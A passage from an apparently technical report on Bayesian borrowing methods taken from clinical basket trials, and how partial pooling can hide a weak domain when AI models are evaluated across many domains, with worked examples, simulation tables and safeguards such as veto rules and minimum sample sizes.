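| 30 | 6.6 points | 0.49 | 70% |
| 60 | 4.6 points | 0.33 | 76% |

With 60 domains, the evaluator has the right τ but would still pass a domain where the AI model fails almost half the time, because the statistical model assumes that the true means are normally distributed. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.6 points would almost never produce a domain 36 points below the rest, so the statistical model attributes most of the shortfall to chance.

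Efron and Morris identified this weakness in the simpler case where the analyst knows the prior distribution of a mean. The usual Bayesian estimate has a large expected error if the true mean is far from the prior's centre. They proposed compromises between that estimate and the direct one that avoid the large errors and still perform well when the normal prior is correct. One such compromise limits how far any estimate can move from the direct one. A limit of one standard error, about 6.6 points with 60 domains, would keep the weak domain's estimate below 59%.

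An outlier is also easier to spot among many domains. In the 60-domain example, the expected standard deviation of scores around the centre under the model is about 8 points, including sampling error, and the weak domain scores 4.4 standard deviations below the centre. With eight domains, it scores only 2.1 standard deviations below, which could easily be chance. An evaluator with 60 domains can therefore find the failing one by comparing each direct estimate with the centre before looking at the pooled results.

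## Models that borrow only from similar domains

The plain hierarchical model pulls every domain's estimate towards one centre, even for a domain where the AI model performs far worse than elsewhere. Statisticians have proposed several modifications meant to let a domain borrow information only from domains with similar results.

The hypothetical twelfth language from the discussion of exchangeability is a useful test for models that borrow only from similar domains. The AI model succeeded on 14 of 20 items in that language and on 89% of items in eleven others, whose success rates had a between-domain spread of 2 points. Plain partial pooling raised the estimate for the twelfth language from 70% to 88%, above the 80% the company requires, as if it had borrowed about 245 items from the other languages.

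### A domain that may stand alone

The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, which Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed in 2016, allows for two possibilities in each domain. If ηᵢ is the logit of the domain's success rate, then

ηᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability w

ηᵢ ~ N(mᵢ, vᵢ) with probability 1 − w

The upper line is the ordinary hierarchical model. In the lower line the domain stands alone, with a prior whose centre mᵢ and variance vᵢ the analyst fixes in advance. Once the scores are in, Bayes' rule updates w:

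updated w = w × E / [w × E + (1 − w) × S]

E is the probability of the domain's score if the domain belongs with the others, and S is the probability of that score if it stands alone. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two models' estimates, with the updated w as the weight on the hierarchical model's estimate.

If every success rate is equally likely in the stand-alone case, a score of 14 out of 20 has a probability of 4.8%. The probability is 1.6% if the language belongs with the other eleven. If w starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.25 after this score, and the estimate is 0.25 × 88% + 0.75 × 68%, or about 73%. The table shows how the result changes with the number of items and the starting value of w.

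| Result in the twelfth language | Starting w | Updated w | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 76% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.5 | below 0.01 | 70% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 83% |

EXNEX separates an outlier from the other domains only if the outlier has enough items of its own. With few items, the result depends heavily on the starting w, and an evaluator who chose 0.9 would get an estimate above the company's limit. Analysts usually fix w at 0.5. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) reported in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that giving w a prior distribution instead makes little difference.

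Their reanalysis of the vemurafenib trial shows how little a small cohort's data can change w, the probability that the cohort belongs with the others. All five cohorts started at 0.5. The lung cohort fell to 0.36. The colorectal cohort had the most unusual result, with no responses, yet it stayed at 0.50, the highest of the five. This is probably because the stand-alone prior was centred on a response rate of 35%, which fits a rate near zero no better than the hierarchical model does.

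Daniells and colleagues propose a modified EXNEX that sets each domain's w from the data. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. The analyst computes this distance between the domain's posterior and each other domain's, subtracts each distance from 1, and averages the results to get w. Before this step, the analyst sets w to zero for any domain whose observed rate differs from every other domain's by more than a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10 percentage points, the colorectal and bile-duct cohorts get a w of zero, and the other three start with a w of 0.74 to 0.79. But the cut-off doesn't exclude two domains that fail by similar amounts, because their rates are close to each other.

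### A homogeneity test that sets τ

Chu and Yuan keep the plain hierarchical model but don't estimate the between-domain spread. They calculate it from T, the chi-squared statistic for how much the baskets' response rates differ:

τ² = exp(a + b × log T)

The analyst finds a and b by simulation before the trial. In the first set of simulated trials, every basket has the target response rate, and the formula must give a τ² of 1 at the median T. In the remaining simulations, the drug works in some baskets and fails in others. The analyst finds the median T for each possible number of effective baskets. At the smallest of these medians, the formula must give a τ² of 80, which means almost no borrowing.

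For four baskets of 30 patients, with a rate of 20% counted as failure and 35% as success, this gives a = −5.98 and b = 6.83. A T of 2.4 then corresponds to a τ² of 1, and a T of 4.6 to a τ² of 80. Even a τ² of 1 allows little borrowing, since a basket of 30 patients at 35% would keep a weight of about 0.87 on its own result. The baskets pool strongly only when their observed rates differ less than they usually would by chance.

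In Chu and Yuan's simulations, the calibrated model had a power of about 81% when the drug worked in all four baskets, only 9 points more than separate analyses. When the drug failed in one basket and had a 45% response rate in the other three, the model wrongly declared the drug effective in the failing basket 12% of the time, compared with about half the time for the plain hierarchical designs. This error rate rose to 20% when the other three baskets had a response rate of only 30%, because the difference between baskets was then too small to raise T much.

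One differing domain can stop borrowing among all the domains. The earlier eight-domain example, with one domain at 52%, gives a T of 21.7. If the evaluator calibrates the model with 70% as failure and 90% as success, borrowing practically ends once T reaches about 11. The weak domain's estimate therefore stays at 52%, but the seven strong domains can't borrow from one another either, although their scores are nearly the same. The evaluator can loosen the calibration so that a single failing domain doesn't stop borrowing, but that domain is then more likely to pass.

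Chu and Yuan also argue that with large samples the model borrows fully when all the true rates are equal. In their proof, they wrongly assume that T shrinks to zero as the samples grow. When the rates are equal, T keeps the same chi-squared distribution. With four domains with equal rates, T exceeds 4.6 about one time in five, and when it does, the model hardly borrows. The mistake matters little in practice because large samples make borrowing unnecessary.

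The abbreviation CBHM refers to two different models. Daniells and colleagues use it for this calibrated model. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (Jin, Riviere and colleagues, 2020) and *Response Rate Estimation in Single-Stage Basket Trials* (Daletzakis, van den Bor and colleagues, 2025) use it for a hierarchical model with a correlated prior. A result for "CBHM" in one comparison therefore may not apply to the CBHM in another.

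### Averaging over groupings, or choosing one

Another approach is to consider every way of dividing the domains into groups. Each division is called a partition, and all domains in a group share exactly the same success rate. In the method of Psioda and colleagues, the analyst calculates how well each partition explains the scores and then averages over all of them:

estimate = Σ P(partition | scores) × (estimate under that partition)

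Suppose the evaluator considers only two partitions, one that groups all twelve languages together and one that separates the twelfth. If both have equal prior probability, the pooled partition has a posterior probability of about 23%, and the estimate for the twelfth language is 73%, the same as with EXNEX. Daniells and colleagues used a prior that weights each partition by the square of its number of groups. Under this prior, separation starts out four times as likely as full pooling, and the estimate falls to 70%.

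A full analysis would include far more partitions. Five domains can be partitioned in 52 ways, twelve in about 4.2 million, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Exact averaging is therefore infeasible for evaluations with 34 or 63 domains.

These models completely pool the domains within a group, which can strongly affect the results for small domains. The bile-duct cohort of the vemurafenib trial had a 33% probability of a response rate above 15% when analysed separately. Model averaging raised this to 65%, more than any other method Daniells and colleagues tried.

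Clustering methods also look for groups of similar domains. Liu and colleagues select the most probable partition and let domains borrow only within its groups, with a weight equal to the partition's posterior probability. Daletzakis and colleagues found that this method moved estimates towards the overall mean less than any other they tested, likely because even the best of many partitions often has a low probability and therefore a low weight. Chen and Lee instead sample many partitions and record how often each pair of domains falls in the same group. Domains that are often grouped together then borrow more from each other in a hierarchical model.

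### Weighting each pair of domains

A *power prior* counts each item from another domain as a fraction of an item. If domain j has xⱼ successes in nⱼ items and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gets in domain i's estimate, then, leaving aside a small initial prior,

estimate = (xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ) / (nᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼnⱼ)

where the sums run over the other domains. A weight of 0.4 makes 50 items from another domain count as 20. Zhou and colleagues build each weight from three factors:

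wᵢⱼ = min(a × nᵢ / n₋ᵢ, 1) × sᵢⱼ × [1 if the observed rates differ by less than Δ, otherwise 0]

Here n₋ᵢ is the total number of items in all the other domains. The factor containing *a* limits each domain to borrowing *a* items for each item of its own. The similarity sᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst estimates it from the scores. The last factor stops borrowing between domains that are too far apart.

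With a = 1, the twelfth language can borrow at most 20 items. Even if its similarity to every other language were 1, its estimate could rise only to (14 + 17.8) / 40, or 79.5%, just below the company's limit. An evaluator can explain this cap to a customer much more easily than a prior on τ.

How much a basket borrows can depend on whether the analyst estimates its weights together or one pair at a time. Zhou and colleagues give an example of five baskets with 2, 9, 11, 13 and 20 responses in 25 patients each. When they estimated all of a basket's weights together, the middle basket, at 44%, borrowed fully from every other basket, including those at 8% and 80%. The other four baskets average 44%, so as a group they looked similar to it. When they estimated the weights one pair at a time, the middle basket borrowed fully from its two neighbours and almost nothing from the baskets at 8% and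 80%.

An older design by Fujikawa and colleagues also weights pairs of domains by the similarity of their posteriors, but it has no cap. It borrows the other domains' priors along with their data. Suppose six domains each have one success in 10 items, and each prior counts as one success and one failure. A separate estimate for each domain is 2 out of 12, or 17%. With full borrowing, the estimate is 12 out of 72, still 17%, although the observed success rate across all 60 items is 10%. Daletzakis and colleagues found that the priors pulled estimates towards 50% in this way in their simulations.

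Two more elaborate models also use pairwise distances. In Jin and colleagues' model, the correlation between two baskets' effects falls as the distance between their posteriors grows. In their own simulations, this gave similar power to EXNEX and sometimes fewer false passes. Zheng and Wason (2019), in *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*, developed a model for continuous outcomes, which would suit evaluations where graders give marks instead of passes and failures. It uses the Hellinger distance between each pair of subgroups as the prior probability that one should borrow only weakly from the other.

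### Which method wins in which scenario

Daniells and colleagues compared the main methods on simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients, where a 15% response rate counted as failure and 45% as success. They set each method's passing threshold to give a basket a 10% chance of falsely passing if the drug worked in none of them. The strict version of modified EXNEX has a cut-off of zero, so a basket borrows only if another basket has exactly the same observed response rate.

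| Method | False passes, drug fails in one basket of five | Power, drug works in all five | Power, drug works in only one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate analyses | 10% | 88% | 87% |
| Plain hierarchical model | 42% | 98% | 86% |
| Calibrated model | 17% | 91% | 81% |
| Model averaging | 24% | 95% | 86% |
| EXNEX | 16% | 92% | 87% |
| Modified EXNEX, strict | 11% | 90% | 88% |

The plain hierarchical model is best when the drug works in every basket and worst when it fails in one. The strict version of modified EXNEX removes almost all of the extra false passes but has only about 2 points more power than separate analyses. The calibrated model does poorly when the drug works in only one basket.

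The ranking also depends on the measure of success. When the drug failed in one basket, model averaging reached the right decision in all five baskets 60% of the time, the highest rate in the table, compared with 54% for separate analyses. But it also passed the failing basket 24% of the time. An evaluator who wants the best chance of getting every decision right would choose model averaging, but one who mainly wants to avoid false passes would not.

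Unequal sample sizes make the trade-off much sharper. Daniells and colleagues repeated the simulations with the vemurafenib trial's actual cohort sizes, which ranged from 7 to 20 patients, and kept the old thresholds. When the drug failed only in the 7-patient basket, that basket passed 8% of the time with separate analyses, 28% with EXNEX and 51% with the plain hierarchical model. When it failed only in the 20-patient basket, the figures were 7%, 17% and 33%. The 7-patient basket also had the most to gain. When the drug worked everywhere, EXNEX raised that basket's power from 68% to 88%, the same 20 points it added to the false pass rate when the drug failed only there. The twelfth language is in the same position, because it has the fewest items and is the most likely to differ.

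When baskets differ in size, the strict rule gives almost the same results as separate analyses, because baskets of 7 and 18 patients, for example, can hardly ever have the same observed rate.

Daletzakis and colleagues looked at the accuracy of the estimates instead of pass-or-fail decisions. They compared seven borrowing methods with direct estimates in six cohorts of 10 to 100 patients. The plain hierarchical model had the smallest average squared error when all the true rates were equal. When the rates differed, no single method was best, though EXNEX was the most consistent. When they differed greatly, direct estimates were at least as accurate as the borrowing methods. With 100 patients per cohort, most methods gave nearly the same estimates.

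Two features of this comparison limit what an evaluator can conclude from it. It averages errors over all six cohorts, so a large error in one outlying cohort counts for only a sixth of the result. In some scenarios, some methods also did well because their priors were centred on 50%, which was the true rate in five of the six cohorts. They wouldn't have this advantage with an AI model that succeeds on 90% of items.

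Much of the difference between methods disappears with tuning, as Broglio and colleagues found for hierarchical models. In simulations with five baskets of up to 25 patients, Zhou and colleagues adjusted their power prior until its worst false-pass rate matched that of EXNEX, 14.3%. Average power was then 80.5% for the power prior and 80.4% for EXNEX. The whole set of simulations took about seven seconds with the power prior and about two hours with EXNEX.

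Sauer and colleagues tuned the Fujikawa design for seven kinds of trial, with 3 to 20 baskets, to find how much borrowing is best in trials of different sizes. Some borrowing was usually worthwhile with three or four baskets, and also with eight baskets of 15 patients. With nine baskets of 23 patients or 20 baskets of 24, the best setting was no borrowing. In the uncapped design, the combined data from so many other baskets can outweigh a basket's own results. Sauer and colleagues recommend separate tests, whatever the size of the trial, for anyone who needs a strict limit on false passes in every basket.

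Many AI evaluations resemble the twenty-basket trial in having dozens of domains with about 25 items in each, but the finding may not fully apply to them. Sauer and colleagues expect that a cap could make some borrowing worthwhile even in large trials. Their twenty-basket trial also had to distinguish response rates of 10% and 35%, which is easier than distinguishing success rates of 80% and 90%, so borrowing was less necessary.

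### Using the same scores twice

All of these methods determine which domains are similar by using the same scores that the analyst wants to improve by borrowing. If those scores are too noisy to give a good estimate, they may also be too noisy to show which domains to borrow from.

Suppose a domain's true success rate is 70%, the other domains are at 90%, and the company requires 80%. The evaluator tests 20 items in the domain and borrows another 20 from the other domains if the score is within 10 points of theirs. The failing domain will score at least 80% by luck about 24% of the time. If it scores exactly 80%, the probability that its true rate exceeds 80% is 41% on its own data (with a uniform prior) and 74% after borrowing. The increase comes entirely from other domains' successes, which are included only because of the lucky score. An unlucky score in an adequate domain has the opposite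 effect, because it prevents borrowing when borrowing would help most.

Similarity measures based on posteriors add to the problem because they can make domains with small samples look similar even when their scores differ. If two domains score 70% and 90% on 10 items each, their similarity (one minus the Hellinger distance between their posteriors) is 0.52. With the same scores on 100 items each, it is 0.02, because the posteriors are narrower and overlap much less. Borrowing is therefore strongest when there is the least data to show whether the domains are similar.

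One reply is that simulations already account for using the data twice. Each simulated trial repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of partners, so the false-pass rates that Daniells and colleagues report include any resulting harm. This is a good answer, but only for the scenarios they simulated. Chu and Yuan add that their formula for τ² is fixed before the trial, so nobody can adjust the borrowing afterwards to get a favourable result. However, the formula still depends on the same noisy scores.

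A more direct solution is to choose which domains borrow from each other without looking at the scores. An evaluator can group domains in advance, for example by putting languages with little training text together, or use an existing taxonomy of tasks (results for one are in the discussion of AI evaluations). EXNEX can then give each group its own common distribution. The groups could still be wrong, and a failing domain in a group of strong ones can have its estimate pulled up as much as before.

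Adjusting for covariates (measured characteristics of the patients or items) can remove some differences before any comparison. Zheng and Wason use regression to adjust each subgroup's treatment effect for patients' baseline characteristics, then measure how similar the adjusted effects are. An evaluator could adjust in the same way for how many earlier models solved each task.

The evaluator can also choose partner domains using earlier models' full results on the same domains, before grading any of the new model's answers. This avoids the circularity because the sampling errors in those earlier results are unrelated to the new model's scores.

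### Choosing the settings for an AI evaluation

Most of the settings in these models have a plain meaning for an evaluator:

| Setting | What the evaluator has to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Failure and target rates (all methods) | The highest success rate that is still inadequate, and the rate expected in an adequate domain |
| w (EXNEX) | How likely this domain is to resemble the others, judged before testing |
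| Stand-alone prior (EXNEX) | A rough guess at the success rate, ignoring the other domains' results |
| Prior on partitions (model averaging, clustering) | How many distinct levels of performance to expect |
| a (power prior) | The most items a domain may borrow for each one of its own |
| Δ (power prior) | The gap in observed success rates at which borrowing stops |

Values of Δ from cancer trials can be badly wrong for AI models. Zhou and colleagues set Δ to 0.4 in their simulations. In the eight-domain example, this would let the domain at 52% borrow from the five domains at 84% or 88%. A Δ of 0.15 would prevent that, but it would also separate some domains that are alike. With 25 items each, two domains with a true rate of 88% have observed rates more than 15 points apart about one time in eight.

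The evaluator should therefore simulate the planned test, with the actual number of items in each domain, before fixing the settings. The simulations should cover cases where only the smallest domain fails, including one where it fails by just a few points, because the methods are least able to recognise that kind of outlier.

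## How pooled estimates can hide a failing domain

An evaluation can miss a failing domain in three ways. The report may give only an overall average, which hides a low score the evaluator has already measured. Partial pooling may raise a failing domain's estimate above the pass mark. Or the domain's sample may be so small that it happens to contain no failures. Reporting each domain's unpooled score solves the first problem and exposes the second, but it doesn't help with the third, because the failures aren't in the data.

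### Averages over domains

If one of k domains scores g points below the others, it lowers the average by only g/k points. A shortfall of 36 points lowers the average of 12 domains by 3 points, and the average of 60 domains by 0.6.

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares systems that detect fake news. One system averages 88.65%, but scores 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science stories. Two others have nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% in their weakest domains. In *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about workplace documents, Gemini-3.1-Pro has the best overall accuracy of eight models and leads in five of the eight domains, but comes fourth in finance. A bank that chose a model by overall accuracy would pass over three that did better on finance documents.

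Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks, and recommend reporting this measure beside the average. Readers can use it to see when an average may be misleading, but not to identify the weak domain. An evaluator who has the domain scores should report those as well.

Studies of the statistical methods also report averages. Kawano and colleagues report that, averaged over their 34 task types, nominal 95% intervals contained the true domain mean 93% to 95% of the time. This coverage would still average 94% if it were 96% in 33 domains and only 30% in the last. In their PRISM data, the domains with the fewest ratings also had the lowest satisfaction. In the sparsest quarter of domains, their preferred pooled model cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7. The model therefore influenced the estimates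 most where users were least satisfied, so coverage in those domains matters more than the average.

### No failures in 25 items

Suppose a company tests a customer-service model for a serious error, such as revealing one customer's data to another. It grades 25 conversations in each of twelve domains and finds no errors. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 5%:

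(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 1.0% for all 300 conversations together and 11.3% for the 25 conversations in a single domain. When n is above 30, the limit is close to 3/n, a rule that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who report operations without complications. The usual normal approximation is useless here because it gives a perfect score a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation usually makes error bars much too small when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items.

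Suppose the model never makes the serious error in eleven domains but makes it in 10% of customer conversations in the twelfth. The average failure rate over the twelve domains is 0.8%, so the company's claim of a rate below 1% is true. The twelfth domain would still have a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of showing no errors in 25 test conversations.

| Items in a domain, none failed | Upper limit on its failure rate | Chance of a clean sample if it fails 10% of the time | Chance of a clean sample if it fails 5% of the time |
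| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 60% |
| 25 | 11% | 7% | 28% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | below 0.01% | 0.6% |

Partial pooling can make a clean result look much stronger than it is. Twelve identical scores give an estimated between-domain spread of zero, so a simple hierarchical model pools the domains completely and gives each the 1% limit. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption that the domains are alike. A Bayesian analysis that averages over possible spreads would give a higher limit, but the prior would largely determine how much higher. If each domain could borrow at most one item per item of its own, as in the capped power prior, it would have 50 clean items and a limit of 6%.

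The 11.3% limit covers all twelve domains at once if none of their samples contains a failure, because the chance that all twelve samples are clean is never higher than the chance that the worst domain's sample is clean. The limit is too low if some domains show failures and the company quotes it only for the clean ones. If the true failure rate were 11.3% everywhere, at least one of the twelve samples would be clean 46% of the time. Raising the limit to about 20% reduces the chance of such a mistake to 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in reliability engineering, where engineers monitor many components and often see no failures.

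Using more revealing test items can be more efficient than adding more items. Kaur points out that a clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed the test. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it does little to distinguish the two rates. Kaur then considers a hypothetical attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that attack fails once, the result is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at those harm rates. But the evaluator needs to know roughly how often the attack succeeds against each kind of model.

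### Why total error is the wrong target

Shrinkage can reduce the total squared error while increasing the error in a weak domain. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a simulation with ten true means, one of them far from the rest. Shrinkage lowers the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubles the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) adds that such outliers reduce the overall benefit of shrinkage.

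A pass mark makes the problem worse, because errors then matter only when they change a decision. In the earlier example of eight domains with 25 items each, the true success rate is 88% in seven domains and 52% in the eighth. If the company passes every domain with an estimate of at least 70%, pooling lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting a strong domain from 0.7% to less than 0.1%. That benefit is tiny because the strong domains were almost certain to pass anyway, but pooling also raises the chance of passing the weak domain from 3% to 16%.

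Morris (2012) adds to the earlier defence of partial pooling. He argues that if the true means follow the model's distribution, partial pooling can reduce the expected error for every component, such as each hospital in his comparison. The error can still be large for a truly exceptional hospital.

### When pooling finds the failing group

Pooling can also make a failing group easier to find. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated trials with 1,000 patients in 25 overlapping subgroups, such as age groups and regions. They measured the treatment effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of disease progression or death on the new drug divided by the rate on the standard one. In one scenario, the new drug was no better than the standard one in a subgroup with 30% of the patients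 (a ratio of 1.00). The ratio was 0.53 in the other two subgroups defined by the same characteristic and 0.68 in all the remaining subgroups.

Wolbers and colleagues compared separate subgroup estimates with estimates from two kinds of shrinkage model. One-way models pool the subgroups defined by one characteristic at a time, and global models pool all 25 together. The ranges in the table come from different priors.

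| Method | Ranks the ineffective subgroup as worst | Interval coverage, ineffective subgroup | Interval coverage, whichever subgroup looks worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate estimates | 51% | 95% | 81% |
| One-way shrinkage | 63–67% | 82–93% | 91–93% |
| Global shrinkage | 65% | 73–81% | 89–92% |

Shrinkage improves the ranking because the subgroups differ in size. Separate estimates for the smallest subgroups are noisy, and with so many subgroups, one where the drug works will often look worst by chance. Shrinkage makes this less likely by moving the noisiest estimates the furthest.

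Partial pooling can also reverse the order of two domains in an AI evaluation. Suppose the centre is 86%, the between-domain spread is 5 points, and one domain scores 70% on 100 items while another scores 60% on 10 items. Partial pooling gives estimates of 75% for the large domain and 82% for the small one. The new order is probably right. If ten domains each have a true rate of 86% and 10 items, at least one of them scores 60% or less about a third of the time.

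This example also shows why coverage falls. The large domain now correctly ranks last, but its estimate has risen by 5 points. In the simulated trials, the shrunken estimates made a drug with no effect in the subgroup appear to reduce the event rate there by about 9% to 21%. A method can therefore rank the failing group correctly more often and still understate how badly it fails.

Partial pooling improves the ranking only when the failing group is fairly large. If every domain has the same number of items and gets the same weight, pooling doesn't change the order. If the failing domain is the smallest, pooling can hide it completely. The hypothetical twelfth language, with 14 successes in 20 items, had a pooled estimate of 88%. Among the eleven languages with 200 items each, the lowest pooled estimate would typically be about 87%, so the failing language would no longer be last.

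In a second simulation with a different kind of outcome, separate estimates found the worst subgroup 70% of the time, one-way models 77% to 79%, and global models about 90%. Part of the global models' advantage came from adjusting for other patient characteristics. When Wolbers and colleagues made the same adjustment in the one-way models, the success rate of those models rose to between 87% and 89%.

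### Why the lowest raw score looks too bad

The last column of the table reflects a selection effect. The lowest of many scores is usually low partly because of bad luck. If all twelve domains have a true success rate of 88% and 25 items each, the lowest score averages about 77%. A company that requires 80% might reject a domain whose true rate meets that standard. In the first simulation by Wolbers and colleagues, the worst separate estimate overstated the hazard ratio by about a third on average. Shrinkage removed most of this bias, so its intervals did better for whichever subgroup looked worst.

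Baseball provides a real example. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses the results of 18 players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. Thurman Munson had the second-lowest average at that point, 0.178. Shrinkage raised his estimate to 0.247, but he then hit 0.316, the second-highest of the group. Over all 18 players, shrinkage reduced the total squared error by 72%.

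The effect works in the other direction for domains that pass. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) study it in Meta's product experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. Meta launches the changes with the best measured results, then finds that they achieve less than expected. The paper shows that a Bayesian estimate needs no further correction when each experiment tests a different change and the prior correctly describes how the true effects vary. It does need correction if a team tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the successful results. Likewise, a developer who reruns one domain's test until the model passes can't rely on partial pooling to correct the final score.

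Coverage for the worst-looking subgroup shows how far to trust an alarming result, which is mainly what an evaluator needs to know when deciding where to test next. Pooled estimates are useful for that decision. Before deployment, coverage for the ineffective subgroup matters more because it shows what happens when a group truly fails, so the domain's own interval should count for more.

### Printing both estimates

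The simplest safeguard is to report each domain's direct estimate, with its interval and number of items, beside the pooled one. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for clinical trials.

One example is GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial with an overall hazard ratio of 0.66. The separate estimate for low-risk patients was 1.17, which suggests harm, but its interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. Shrunken estimates for the same patients ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model and prior, and all suggested benefit. A reader who saw only one of these estimates would be too confident of either harm or benefit.

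If a report prints both estimates, a developer can quote whichever is higher. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance what to do when a domain's two estimates fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Grading more items in that domain is a sensible default.

### Predicting each domain from the others

Another check is to leave one domain out, predict its score from the others and compare the prediction with the actual score. In the eight-domain example, the weak domain's score of 52% is 2.4 standard deviations below the centre when that domain is included in calculating the centre and spread. It is 5.2 standard errors below the other seven domains' average of 88%, or 4.1 if the evaluator allows for a true spread of 5 points between domains.

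The check is less decisive for the twelfth language. If its true rate were 89% like the others, it would still score this low about 2% of the time. Across twelve such comparisons, at least one result this unlikely would occur by chance about one time in five.

Predictions based on other domains may also be least accurate for the domains that matter most. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tests 13 models on ten categories of risky conversation. The two categories with the most negative scores had maximum correlations of 0.33 and 0.34 with any other category, so good results elsewhere would be a poor guide to performance in those two.

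Kawano and colleagues use a related check to choose between statistical models. They hold out a fifth of each domain's graded items at a time, predict the domain's score from the rest of the data and correct for the noise in the held-out scores. On PRISM, the resulting error estimate was within about 7% of the true error. But the check weights each domain's error by its share of traffic, so it can favor a statistical model that has a large error in a domain with little traffic. An evaluator should also look at the results for each domain, although these will be noisier.

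### Heavy-tailed priors

A heavy-tailed prior allows for a few extreme domains, unlike a normal prior. The table shows the results of three methods on the earlier example of 60 domains with 25 items each, with a centre of about 87% and a spread of 4.6 points. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so it shrinks extreme results less, and the method by Mudd and colleagues shrinks them less than the Laplace does.

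| Method | Estimate for a domain scoring 52% | Estimate for a domain scoring 76% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal prior | 76% | 84% |
| Laplace prior | 65% | 84% |
| Mudd and colleagues | 56% | 82% |

The heavier tails prevent the very weak domain from passing at 70%, but all three methods would still pass the moderately weak one at 80%. The benefit was also modest in the trial simulations, where global models with a heavy-tailed prior found the ineffective subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a normal prior. Coverage for that subgroup was 73–81% instead of 65–74%.

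An extreme domain can distort the estimates for the others too. Kadhem (2026), in *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials*, proves that a single hospital with bad enough measurements can shift a normal model's estimates for every other hospital without limit, and that a Laplace prior prevents this. The proof for the normal model assumes a fixed spread between hospitals. If the analyst estimates the spread, an extreme hospital raises it, which weakens the pooling. Success rates also can't go below zero, which limits the distortion in an AI evaluation.

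Efron and Morris's method protects more directly against hiding a failing domain, because it limits how far shrinkage can move each estimate. In the baseball example, a limit of one standard error loses only about 10% of the benefit of shrinkage.

### Minimum samples and vetoes

None of these safeguards can reveal a failure that the sample doesn't contain, so each domain also needs a minimum number of its own items. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a domain, an evaluator needs 29 items if the model fails 10% of the time there and 59 if it fails 5% of the time. Across twelve domains, the totals are 348 and 708 items.

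Under a veto rule, the company rejects any domain with a poor direct score, whatever its pooled estimate. Suppose it requires at least 18 successes in 25 items. A domain with a true success rate of 52% would pass only 3% of the time, but one with a true rate of 70% would pass about half the time. If twelve domains all had true rates of 88%, the rule would reject at least one of them about 8% of the time.

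For serious errors, the company might want to reject a domain after a single failure. This rule has a 93% chance of catching a domain where the model fails 10% of the time. But if a failure rate of 0.5% is acceptable and all twelve domains have exactly that rate, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them will show a failure. It makes more sense to run a larger test of a domain after a single failure than to reject it automatically.

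## Which error rates can be guaranteed when domains share data

A guarantee that the false-pass rate is at most 5% can apply to one domain or to the whole set, and it can hold for every possible model or only for some. These distinctions matter less when each domain is tested separately. When domains share data, a design that keeps the rate within 5% for one model can far exceed it for another.

### Per-domain and familywise rates

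The *per-domain false-pass rate* is the probability that a particular inadequate domain passes. The *familywise error rate* is the probability that at least one inadequate domain passes. If a model is exactly at the limit in all twelve domains and the tests are independent, each with a 5% false-pass rate, the familywise rate is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Both rates depend on the true domain means, which the evaluator doesn't know. Statisticians call the case where the model is inadequate in every domain the *global null*. A design has *weak control* if it keeps the error rate below the limit in that case, and *strong control* if it does so whatever the true means are, including when the model fails in one domain and does well in the rest.

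With separate tests, weak control is enough. A domain's false-pass rate doesn't depend on the other domains, and the familywise rate is highest under the global null, when every domain is inadequate and there are the most chances for a false pass. With borrowing, a failing domain is more likely to pass when the others do well, so the global null is no longer the worst case. Most of the trial simulations described earlier set their thresholds at the global null, which is how a failing basket in Chu and Yuan's simulations could pass more than half the time.

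### The cost of correcting for twelve tests

The simplest way to limit the familywise rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For twelve domains and a familywise rate of 5%, each test may have a false-pass rate of only 0.42%. In the sample-size formula, 2.638 then replaces 1.645:

n = [ (2.638 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 171

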